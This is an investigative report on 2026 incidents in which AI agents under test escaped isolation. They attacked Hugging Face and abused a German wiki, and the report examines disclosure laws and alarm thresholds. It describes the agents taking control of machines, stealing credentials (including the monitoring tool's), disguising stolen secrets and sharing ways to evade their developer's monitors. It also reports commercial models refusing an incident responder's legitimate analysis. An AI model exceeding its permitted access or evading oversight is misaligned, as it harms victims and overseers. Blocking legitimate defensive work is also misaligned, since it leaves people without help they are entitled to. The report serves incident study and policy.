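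The observations also did not clearly belong to any one profession. OpenAI concedes that new kinds of agent behaviour do not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. The people who train models would normally deal with cheating on a task, while the security team would deal with a compromised server. At Petro Rabigh, the division between plant engineers and security specialists had a similar effect.

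### Eleven days without an alarm

OpenAI's chronology lists no alarm between the agents' return to the internet on 8 July and the alert of 19 July, although the agents were active in that period. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the new board by 13 July, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

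On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent's attempt to reach the internet. The attempt could have served as a warning, but the chronology does not mention that it set off an alarm. In detection terms, the whole episode was a miss. Staff had just repaired the service and may have taken the lack of alarms as a sign that the repair had worked. Manzey and colleagues measured this kind of reliance in their experiments.

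No decision at OpenAI is known to have ended the attack. METR found that many agents' runs stopped early on 12 July but does not know why. Hugging Face's security team dealt with the rest.

### A weekend at Hugging Face

The agents first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, according to OpenAI, and they ran their own commands there from 16:07. Their last recorded action came at 14:14 on Monday 13 July, about 58 hours after the first extraction. Hugging Face's technical timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (published 27 July 2026), similarly gives "two and a half days", as quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*.

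AI helped detect the intrusion. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes using a language model to sort security alarms and separate real signals from everyday noise. The company says that connections between several signals exposed the attack.

Those signals did not at first produce an urgent response. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT company noze, reports that several layers of security software produced signals, but the system did not raise their priority as it should have, so the signals were never connected while the attack was under way. The security firm Anzenna instead describes the alert as "Correlated correctly, never paged". The two accounts differ on whether the software connected the signals, but both trace the failure to the priority it gave them.

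It is unclear when Hugging Face first paged a member of staff. noze times the agents' first and last actions to the minute and reports that the last one came after the security team had cut network access, but it gives no time for a page. The disclosure of Thursday 16 July dates the detection to "earlier this week", which suggests Monday. If so, the agents went uninterrupted for most of the weekend. The company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal pages someone within minutes "any day of the week", which also suggests a gap in weekend cover.

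The agents' cautious behavior may have helped them go unnoticed, since ordinary users have nothing to complain about when everything still works. Adrien Carreira, who co-wrote the timeline, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was behaving somewhat cautiously, according to Fortune (2026). At OpenAI, by contrast, the agents had drawn responders to a server by accidentally overloading it.

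Hugging Face still reacted much faster than OpenAI, in three days at most. Its judgement was easier, because a stranger running commands on a company's working servers is rarely innocent, whereas the same activity in OpenAI's test environment had an obvious innocent explanation.

### The models that refused to help

Hugging Face had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events to find out what the agents had done. Its staff first tried commercial AI models, but the analysis required submitting large numbers of real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. Hugging Face complains that such filters cannot distinguish a person responding to an attack from an attacker. noze identifies the models as Claude Opus and Fable, both made by Anthropic.

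The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), on the company's own computers. This also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company's systems. Hugging Face estimated that AI analysis did in hours what would normally take days.

Kumari reports in *Decoded* that the filters slowed the investigation, but the public accounts do not include the length of the delay. Nothing in them suggests that the refusals delayed Hugging Face in cutting off the agents. They affected the next stage, when the company had to work out which passwords and keys to replace. That stage mattered because the agents had disguised much of what they took. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets.

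A filter that blocks an incident responder has raised a false alarm and acted on it automatically. A mistaken refusal normally delays a user by a few minutes. In an emergency it does much more harm, and the person affected may have no one to appeal to. But a provider can't simply accept a user's claim to be investigating an attack, since an attacker could make the same claim. Hugging Face said explicitly that it was not arguing against safety measures. It advised other companies to test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

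### How the two companies found the connection

When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, it did not know which model had driven it. It suggested that the model might have been a commercial one whose safeguards someone had defeated, or an open-weight one without restrictions. Both explanations involved a hostile operator. Hugging Face did not mention the possibility that an AI developer had lost control of its own test.

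OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data. (Willison dates this to 16 July.) The disclosure of the attack described thousands of actions by agents in short-lived, isolated computing environments, apparently run by software built for security research. OpenAI had been running tens of thousands of agents in isolated environments on a hacking test. Few organisations can have fitted the description so well, and OpenAI could have checked whether the agents were its own by searching its records for traffic to Hugging Face. Nothing in OpenAI's report indicates that anyone compared the description with its own test on 17 July.

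The discovery came through a separate event on 19 July, when agents set off the monitoring tool by attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, which OpenAI says played no part in the Hugging Face intrusion. The agents gained further access while the response was starting.

| Time (UTC) | Since the alarm | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 19 July, 12:03 | – | The monitoring tool raises an alarm |
| 14:43 | 2 h 40 min | Agents have access to 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself |
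| 15:59 | 3 h 56 min | Agents take full control of an underlying machine |
| 16:48 | 4 h 45 min | An agent creates an administrator account |
| 17:34 | 5 h 31 min | An agent solves the assigned challenge |
| 17:37 | 5 h 34 min | Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July, 00:55 | 12 h 52 min | Responders delete the administrator account |

The alarm came just after five on a Sunday morning in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. OpenAI does not say when someone first read it, so it is unclear how much of the delay was spent noticing the alarm, diagnosing the problem or getting permission to respond. The loss of credentials for the monitoring tool made the delay especially dangerous, because agents with those credentials might have been able to interfere with later alarms, though OpenAI does not report that they tried.

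The responders stopped the runs without knowing of any connection with Hugging Face. In the first hours of 20 July, they also removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 sections of Artifactory that agents had used for messages. This clean-up then led to the discovery of the connection.

Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside service, and OpenAI told Hugging Face so that it could cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. Its own investigation had also turned up the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the outside account used to store the files. These three matches made coincidence implausible.

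Each company held part of the evidence. Hugging Face had an OpenAI address in its records, although OpenAI's report does not say when Hugging Face's investigators found it or recognised it as OpenAI's. OpenAI had the agents and the stolen credentials. Outsiders still knew nothing of this on 20 July, when Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported the attack without naming its source. The next day, OpenAI announced that it was responsible.

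OpenAI took longer to stop everything involved. It reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the family of experimental models, but it found and shut down one more version on 29 July. The case shows how much attribution can depend on a chance exchange between two security teams.

### How much does hindsight excuse?

OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". The reference to hindsight is partly fair, because these signals, like those at Petro Rabigh, were harder to recognise at the time.

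The excuse is strongest for the signals in May, when notes between agents were new and may have looked like a curiosity. It also has some force for the July repair, when responders did not know what the agents would do next. It is weakest for 27 June, when responders had the important facts but lacked a rule, or perhaps the inclination, to treat a partial failure of isolation as a reason to stop. OpenAI has since told staff to pause an activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false.

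In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, the security engineer Horatau (2026) calls the incident "a major security operational failure rather than an AI capability result". He argues that engineers have known for decades that isolated environments fail, and that they normally plan for it. OpenAI put a model trained to find weaknesses into an environment where every agent could reach the same service. On this view, people could have recognized at the time that a message board between supposedly isolated agents was a security problem.

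His argument about the design of the environment is convincing, but he explains less about how the alarm looked to the person on call, and he too was writing after the event. One of his criticisms seems mistaken. He blames the clean-up after the first break-in for leaving behind material that agents used again on 19 July, but OpenAI dates the theft of a key to Artifactory to 13 July, eight days after that clean-up began. If this was the key that agents reused, it was still there because nobody at OpenAI had yet noticed the second break-in.

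OpenAI also claims that its present monitoring system, which reads its models' written reasoning, would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. This is plausible, but the company was judging its own system on an incident whose details it already knew. OpenAI does not say how many false alarms the system would have raised in the same weeks. The company had already had fourteen days' warning from the alarm of 27 June, and another page would have helped only if the person who received it had stopped the runs.

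### What the outside reviewers could examine

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, to study the incident. Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits in July and August 2026. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, including the agents' reasoning, and the messages from the main board.

The review is valuable evidence about the agents, but METR acknowledges some limits. The transcripts were so long that the reviewers left much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. A small share of the relevant activity was missing from the data. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, though METR says nothing important to its conclusions was lost except where the report notes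 otherwise. METR stands by its findings but admits that a wish not to discourage other companies from inviting reviewers influenced some of its drafting decisions.

The review does not settle the dispute about the alarms. OpenAI chose the period it covered, 26 June to 13 July, which excludes the sighting in May and the alarm of 19 July. The alarms of 27 June and 5 July fall within that period, but the reviewers asked about the agents' behaviour, and nearly all the transcripts they read came from 7 July or later. They did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication or check its claims. According to The Decoder, METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents and acknowledges that a full one could take weeks or months. So far, only OpenAI has given an account of the decision to let the run continue, and that account includes no reason for it.

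## How do victims and authorities learn that an AI system caused an incident?

Hugging Face knew within days that an AI system had attacked it, and it learned whose system it was when its staff and OpenAI's compared stolen credentials. Other organisations whose websites AI agents misused in 2026 had less evidence. One mistook the agents for spammers, and another noticed nothing until OpenAI emailed it almost twelve weeks after the event. In both cases the best evidence of who was responsible was in the developer's records, so what outsiders knew depended on when the developer searched them and when it told someone.

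| Case | Date of the event | Who noticed first | What they first thought it was | When the developer knew | When the victim or a government heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DseWiki (OpenAI) | From 24 May, for about two months | A volunteer moderator, on 2 June | Spam | Unknown; reportedly weeks before 4 September | Wiki: unknown. European Commission: date unknown, and accounts conflict |
| RubyGems (OpenAI) | May, day unknown | Unknown; outside researchers published in September | Unknown | Unknown | RubyGems: unknown. European Commission: aware by 18 September, without a formal report |
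| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 18 June | OpenAI, in a review of old runs | Services Australia treated the news as a possible software flaw | By 12 August | 10 September |
| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April, days unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; public on 30 July | Unknown |
| Three companies (Google) | May, day unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; in the press by late September | Unknown |

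### Spam on a dormant wiki

DseWiki is a German-language site about programming that anyone can edit, though few people still used it. OpenAI's agents first managed to write to it on 24 May and began using it on a large scale on 16 June, according to The Rundown's *Earlier OpenAI agent swarm raises fresh safety and disclosure questions*. The agents exchanged answers there to the tasks OpenAI had set them, and advice on evading OpenAI's restrictions.

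Business Today (2026) reports that the moderator saw the first odd posts on 2 June and spent six weeks deleting pages by hand, which took tens of hours. On 19 June, the agents worked out that pages were disappearing in alphabetical order and made backup pages whose names began with "ZZZ". Over the next five days, the moderator deleted about 100 pages a day.

The moderator had good reason to think the pages were spam, which is what volunteer wikis normally get. Deleting them was also safe, unlike the restarts at Marshall. But only OpenAI could stop the agents, which could write new pages faster than one person could delete them.

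Nobody publicly identified the visitors to the German wiki until late August, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*. The Nightingale collective, a group of independent researchers, found more than 15,000 edits by agents. The figure of 18,000 in some reports seems to include posts on other sites. Reuters published the findings on 4 September, and OpenAI confirmed the incident the next day.

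The important gap in this account is the date OpenAI found out. According to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026), unnamed OpenAI employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, and did not say when it had learned of the activity. The Nightingale researchers noticed that the edits stopped abruptly after people with links to OpenAI visited the site. They inferred that staff had found the agents and shut them down, which is plausible, but the agents' tasks could have ended around then anyway.

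The first edit also came two days before an internal OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet without permission, on about 26 May. Whether that team saw the wiki is unknown.

### Eighty-eight days at Services Australia

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a detailed timeline of the breach, which involved a portal that gives researchers statistics from Australia's public health insurance scheme. It draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal, later had to hand over to parliament.

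On 18 June US time (early on 19 June in Canberra), an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then turned to the portal. It found a way to make the server run instructions sent through the public reporting page, without an account or password. It read parts of the internal program files, listed other files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

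OpenAI discovered this while searching old evaluation and training runs after the Hugging Face attack, and its security team had a record of it by 12 August. On 10 September, at 2.42 am Canberra time, OpenAI emailed an address where Services Australia collects security tips from the public. Staff first read the message almost 36 hours later. They started testing the claim after the weekend, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline at 6 pm that day.

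That was 88 days after the breach. Up to 54 days passed before OpenAI recorded the event, and at least 29 more before it told anyone. The remaining days, fewer than six, passed in Australia. The agent was long gone, but anyone else who found the flaw it had used could have exploited it throughout the 88 days.

The wording of OpenAI's message may have caused some of the delay in Australia. OpenAI reported a "security vulnerability", and agencies often receive such reports from strangers. The email also explained that an OpenAI model had used the flaw to read files, but Services Australia first checked whether the flaw was real and then rated the incident "low" in impact. The rating described the damage fairly, but it did not convey that an AI developer's agent had broken into a government server without being asked to, which ministers and Australia's AI Safety Institute would want to know.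 The responsible minister's advisers heard on 17 September, and the institute heard on 19 September.

Officials did not rush to disclose the breach either. The agency's chief information security officer, Garrett McDonald, planned to ask OpenAI not to announce anything without mutual agreement. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach on 24 September, two weeks after the email, and said he was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

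OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October that the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to those affected. He now thought it "better to inform even with partial information", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Weighing the harm of a false alarm against the harm of a late one supports his second view. A private message in August that a model had probably entered the server would have done OpenAI little harm if it had turned out to be wrong, and the agency could have closed the portal while both sides investigated.

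### Breaches in tests at Anthropic and Google

Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations that dated back to April. Anadolu Agency (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, reports that a malicious software package made by one of the models ran on 15 systems. The announcement came at least three months after the earliest of these tests. It is unknown how much of that time Anthropic spent unaware of the breaches and how much it spent investigating them.

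The Google case is even less well documented. According to the Ukrainian news site BZH, Google's Gemini model gained access to the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test in May. The site calls this the first known case of its kind, which may be wrong, since Anthropic's faulty tests began in April. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, has also named Google DeepMind and Meta among the companies whose agents got out of control.

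Late reporting is common in the industry. Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI have all reported such incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*.

### Why a victim usually cannot tell

Agents work through the same services as people. The agents on DseWiki used an editing page open to everyone, and the agent in the Medicare portal used a public reporting page. Neither case required a stolen password, so there was no login from an unfamiliar location, which often reveals an intruder.

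When agents do use an account, it may belong to someone else. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) describes how this caused confusion about the Hugging Face attack. Modal Labs, which rents out computing power, said that OpenAI's agent had accessed its systems. Hugging Face then clarified that nobody had compromised Modal's infrastructure. One of Modal's customers had left a service open to the internet, and the agents had launched the attack from there. OpenAI said its models had broken into four accounts on four public services. An investigator who traces an attack to such an account finds an innocent customer and has to persuade another company to search further.

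Account names are also weak evidence, because anyone can choose them. About half of the accounts on DseWiki had names that referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". In June, no one had publicly reported agents gathering on wikis, so a spammer or a joker was a more likely explanation, even though the names seem to point to OpenAI in hindsight.

Albanese said that the Medicare portal had repeatedly refused the agent's requests before the agent found a way around the refusals. These refusals were a possible warning sign, but public websites routinely refuse requests from broken links, search engines and curious visitors, so a run of refusals is an unreliable alarm. The government is examining why its systems missed the breach. Kwon agreed with a suggestion that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email.

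The developer's logs can link an action on someone else's server to a model, a task and the model's written reasoning, but only if someone searches them. Kwon's company was using about 7,000 specialised processors to search some 50 petabytes of data, which cost more than 500,000 US dollars a day, and had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. Virkkunen said in November that the companies themselves sometimes do not know what their agents are doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

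The law firm act legal also explains in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* that the European Commission wants developers to document events continuously, because relevant information has often been lost or overwritten by the time they learn of an incident. The same applies to victims. Services Australia still had logs to compare with OpenAI's account, but an organisation that deletes its logs after 60 days would have had none.

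Outsiders can discover some incidents that would otherwise be missed. After the DseWiki report, volunteers kept finding more sites where agents had gathered, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). But outsiders can find only the traces that agents leave in public, so they could not have found the test file on the Medicare server.

### What the law requires, and when

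The European Union, California and New York each require AI developers to report serious incidents. The EU requirement is in Article 55 of the AI Act, which applies to the makers of the most capable general-purpose models. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, gives the details.

| Rule | What triggers the duty | When the clock starts | How long it runs | Who hears | Maximum penalty |
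|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 | A "serious incident": death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment | No starting point given | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
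| EU code of practice | The same harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | When the developer becomes aware that its model was involved | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The same | None of its own |
| California, SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" (explained below) | When the developer discovers it | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour case, a suitable authority such as the police | $1 million per violation |
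| New York, RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Much the same as in California | When the developer determines that an incident has occurred | 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Press reports have confused the Act with the code. Nolan attributes a fifteen-day reporting limit, and a two-day limit for the worst incidents, to Article 55 of the Act, but both limits are in the code. Article 55 requires reporting "without undue delay", as The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* correctly states. The confusion may come from Article 73, which also has limits of two and fifteen days but covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that help run critical infrastructure. Because Article 55 sets no fixed limit, a developer that has not signed the code can argue about what delay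 is "undue".

California's definition needs more explanation. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their theft or alteration, if it results in death or injury;
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means roughly that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over a billion dollars of damage;
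- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Every reporting deadline with a defined start begins to run only when the developer finds out about the incident. At Services Australia, that would have excluded up to 54 of the 88 days. It also gives a company some reason not to search its old logs, since any incident it finds must then be reported. The European rules partly counter this, because Article 55 and the code also require developers to keep track of relevant information.

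None of these rules requires the developer to tell the victim. Developers report to a regulator, which may not know that a particular wiki or agency needs a warning. Other laws, such as those on leaks of personal data, can require more, but OpenAI found no sign that the Medicare agent had accessed any personal data.

### Would these rules have covered DseWiki?

The wiki incident fits none of the EU code's categories well. Nobody died, nothing was stolen, and the measurable harm was the evenings a volunteer lost. Posting on a site that anyone can edit is hardly a cybersecurity breach of that site, and OpenAI disputed the word "hacking", according to the AI Incident Database's *DSEWiki* entry. The agents' escape from OpenAI's own restrictions looks more like a cybersecurity breach. If it counted, OpenAI had five days to report it after becoming aware of it. OpenAI has not published the date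 it became aware, so outsiders cannot tell whether it would have met the deadline.

A threshold that applies to each event separately is especially likely to miss this kind of case, because each of the 15,000 edits was trivial. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, January 2026) warned that the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 assumed one system at fault and one occurrence, although serious harm could build up from interactions between many agents. Its example was the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading programs reacted to each other and share prices collapsed within minutes.

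It is also unclear whether OpenAI reported the wiki to the European Commission. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirmed in early September that a report had arrived but would not say when. On 18 September, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* stated that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face attack but not the wiki. Regnier's statement is the better evidence because he spoke for the body that receives the reports, though the two accounts may refer to different kinds of filing. Euractiv also reported that OpenAI had filed no formal report on RubyGems, a software package registry where, according to outside researchers, OpenAI's agents tried to exploit a security flaw in May. OpenAI said that it could not confirm this and that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks.

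Three of the four categories in California's law require death, injury or a catastrophe, which rules them out. The fourth comes closer because the agents were sharing ways to hide from OpenAI's monitors, and apparently nobody had designed a test to provoke that. A prosecutor would still struggle to show that cheating on tasks "materially increased" a risk of mass death or billion-dollar damage. New York's law would probably lead to the same result, and it was not yet in force.

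Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told Nolan that the transparency laws passed in the United States so far "wouldn't actually cover these events". He is probably right under these definitions, though the fourth category is slightly open to interpretation.

### Would they have covered the Medicare portal?

The agent ran its own instructions on a government server, which is a cybersecurity breach in any ordinary sense. It is less clear whether the breach was "serious", because the files held aggregate statistics and program settings. If it was, and if European rules had applied, the five-day reporting period would have started by 12 August and ended by 17 August, at least 24 days before OpenAI emailed the Australian government. But the server was in Australia, and the report would have gone to the AI Office in Brussels.

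Neither California's 15-day deadline nor New York's 72-hour deadline would have applied, because nobody was hurt and there was no sign of a catastrophic risk. If they had applied, California's would have ended on 27 August and New York's on 15 August. If New York officials had received a report by their deadline and passed the warning on at once, Australia would have heard 26 days sooner, which is less than a third of the 88 days.

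In Europe, lawyers also dispute whether the AI Act covers incidents caused by unreleased models, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) and Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The duties in Article 55 apply to models on the market, but an unreleased model did most of the damage at Hugging Face and broke into the Medicare portal. A Commission official told Punto Informatico that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face. Courts have not yet considered this reading. Herbosch's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) concludes that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be.

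California's law does not have this gap, because it covers models a developer has trained, released or not. A law that combined California's scope with the EU code's five-day category for cyber breaches would have covered the Medicare portal more clearly than either does alone.

### OpenAI's own framework

When OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident, it wrote that it was "past time for us to define standards" for sharing such events, according to Gizmodo. The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain* reports that OpenAI said it had not disclosed the incident because the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already described. OpenAI calls such behaviour "misalignment", meaning that a model acts against its intended goals, instructions or limits.

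The claim that no standard exists is only partly true, because OpenAI had signed the EU code, as The Next Web notes in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. The outlet accepts, however, that the code doesn't clearly cover agents that misbehave without causing a breach or measurable harm. OpenAI's internal rules may have had a similar gap. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section on reporting "critical safety incidents" to outsiders, but that is California's term for much graver events.

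OpenAI published the promised framework on 16 September, together with six reports of earlier incidents. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, any employee may flag a possible case, and safety staff then assign it to one of three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish within six business days if a case is ready for disclosure, and within twelve if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases, including those where OpenAI may have to notify an outside party, have no fixed timetable.

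A breach like the one at the Medicare portal would presumably go on the track with no deadline, so the framework would be slowest when people outside the company most need the information. An organisation can tell a victim privately within a day and publish weeks later, after fixing the flaw. Kwon told the inquiry in October that OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately and keep them informed, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). That would address the delay, but it depends on the company keeping its word.

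The first six reports also show how late disclosure has been. In the oldest case, from October 2025, a model that could not find a source uploaded a file to a public hosting service so that it could cite the file. In April 2026, agents told to use only local files put files on the public internet to share them with each other. OpenAI did not publish either account until September 2026.

Critics object mainly that the company still decides what to reveal. Johnston wants legislators to extend the existing laws so that the public learns of the next incident whichever company causes it. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and Ryan says it refused to answer. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, asked whether OpenAI had stonewalled Congress while reporting to the EU. If it did, that would be good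 evidence that a legal duty changes what companies disclose, but nobody can check this without the date of the European report.

A legal duty to report would still need a threshold, which involves the same trade-off as an alarm threshold. If developers had to report every instance of misalignment, officials might skim the reports, but a threshold at death or catastrophe would miss every incident in the table at the start of this section. Unauthorised access to somebody else's computer would be a workable middle point, since it is fairly easy to recognise and there is always a specific victim who could use the warning. This threshold would cover the Medicare portal and the Anthropic and Google breaches, but probably not DseWiki, where the agents used a page that was open to all.

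OpenAI no longer opposes mandatory reporting. Kwon told the Australian committee that the company would welcome it, and the government is considering it as part of AI safety legislation planned for 2027.

### What Brussels has asked

The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against makers of general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August, some of them about model safety and outside testing, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. These requests are the mildest of its powers. It can also evaluate a model itself, and fine a company for giving incomplete answers or breaking the substantive rules. For a developer with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine would be €600 million, several hundred times California's penalty for one violation.

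In October, Virkkunen confirmed an inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic. On 6 November the AI Office sent both companies further questions about how many incidents had happened, which models had caused them and which incidents had affected Europe. Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the companies had been filing reports, but that the reports did not give an overall picture and the Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

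According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), companies were still deciding at the end of November what to report, when and how. By then the Commission had announced no fine, and its questions to OpenAI and Anthropic were about facts those companies were best placed to know.

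## Why do managers and officials wait once a warning has reached them?

People who have a warning and the power to act on it often wait for confirmation. OpenAI had a record of the Medicare breach at least 29 days before it told anyone in Australia, and it says it used the time to establish the facts. People may also wait because they are following a rule that sets a high threshold for action, doubt that the decision is theirs, or fear violating someone's privacy.

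Fear of blame gives managers and officials another reason to wait. If an official sends a whole city home and no flood comes, everyone knows by the next morning, but if she waits an hour and people drown, someone has to work out later that an earlier warning would have saved them. If she acts in time and prevents a disaster, her decision may look needless. People also tend to judge harm from acting more harshly than harm from doing nothing. In *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (1990), the psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron found that many people would refuse a vaccine that might kill a child, even if the disease was more likely to kill the child.

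If ignoring a real danger harms the public 100 times as much as acting on a false alarm, then under the cost rule described earlier an official should act once the chance of danger passes about 1 per cent. Suppose she would be blamed 100 times as much for a harmful delay as for a false alarm, but investigators trace only one harmful delay in ten to the person responsible. Her expected blame for a delay is then only ten times that for a false alarm, so she protects herself best by waiting until the chance of danger passes about 9 per cent, and she may sincerely describe this as being careful.

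### A flagged account at OpenAI

In June 2025, a ChatGPT user in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, described scenarios of gun violence to the chatbot, and OpenAI's automated system flagged the account. About a dozen employees discussed alerting the Canadian police, but management decided against it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. OpenAI banned the account. On 10 February 2026, the user, aged 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and an educator at the local secondary school, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT activity flagged internally 7 months before tragedy* (2026). She then apparently killed herself.

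It is unclear how long the employees debated. The "several days" in The Decoder's account is the period over which the user wrote her messages. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, told Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, in a letter that the human review and the ban took place in June 2025, which suggests that the debate lasted weeks at most. The shooting came 225 to 254 days after the ban, depending on the day in June when the ban was imposed.

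OpenAI says it considered referring the account to the police but that the account did not meet its threshold. According to CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026), the activity had to indicate "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". The violence therefore had to be soon as well as likely. Someone who will attack in eight months fails the imminence test however dangerous she is, so the reviewers could have applied the rule correctly without telling anyone.

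Requiring a threat to be imminent makes sense for an emergency call, because the police can't stand guard for eight months. It makes less sense as a condition for telling the police anything, since a slower threat leaves more time to make enquiries. However, nobody has shown that the user was already planning an attack in June, and she may have formed the plan much later.

### The case for a high threshold

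OpenAI said it avoided what it called over-enforcement because unannounced police visits can distress a young person and the family, and because referrals raise privacy concerns. Many people write violent fiction or confide thoughts they will never act on, and some might stop seeking help if they expected a chatbot's owner to report them.

The number of users, which O'Leary puts in the hundreds of millions, makes this problem much larger. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 of 500 million users are planning a serious attack, and that OpenAI refers 80 per cent of them and 1 in 100,000 of everyone else to the police. The police would receive about 5,040 names, of which 40 would be real threats, so there would be 125 innocent people for each dangerous one. If a police visit prevents one planned attack in ten, the police would visit 1,250 innocent people for each attack prevented. Some people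 would accept that to save eight lives, but it would be a real burden on the innocent people visited.

Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, expects stricter reporting to flag more people wrongly. In CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026), he recalls that automatic reporting of child sexual abuse images flagged parents who had photographed their own child in the bath. He also points out that a chatbot doesn't form a view of the user as it talks, the way a psychiatrist does of a patient, so the company needs a separate system to assess the conversation.

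These arguments apply most strongly to the automatic flag. By the time a dozen employees were discussing one account, OpenAI had filtered out almost everyone else, so the danger was presumably much more likely to be real than in the example. British Columbia alleges in a lawsuit that the reviewers found a credible risk and recommended a referral, according to Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for 'aiding and abetting'*. The Next Web (2026) reports only that some of them recommended contacting the police. The difference matters because leaders need better reasons to overrule a unanimous recommendation than to settle a disagreement.

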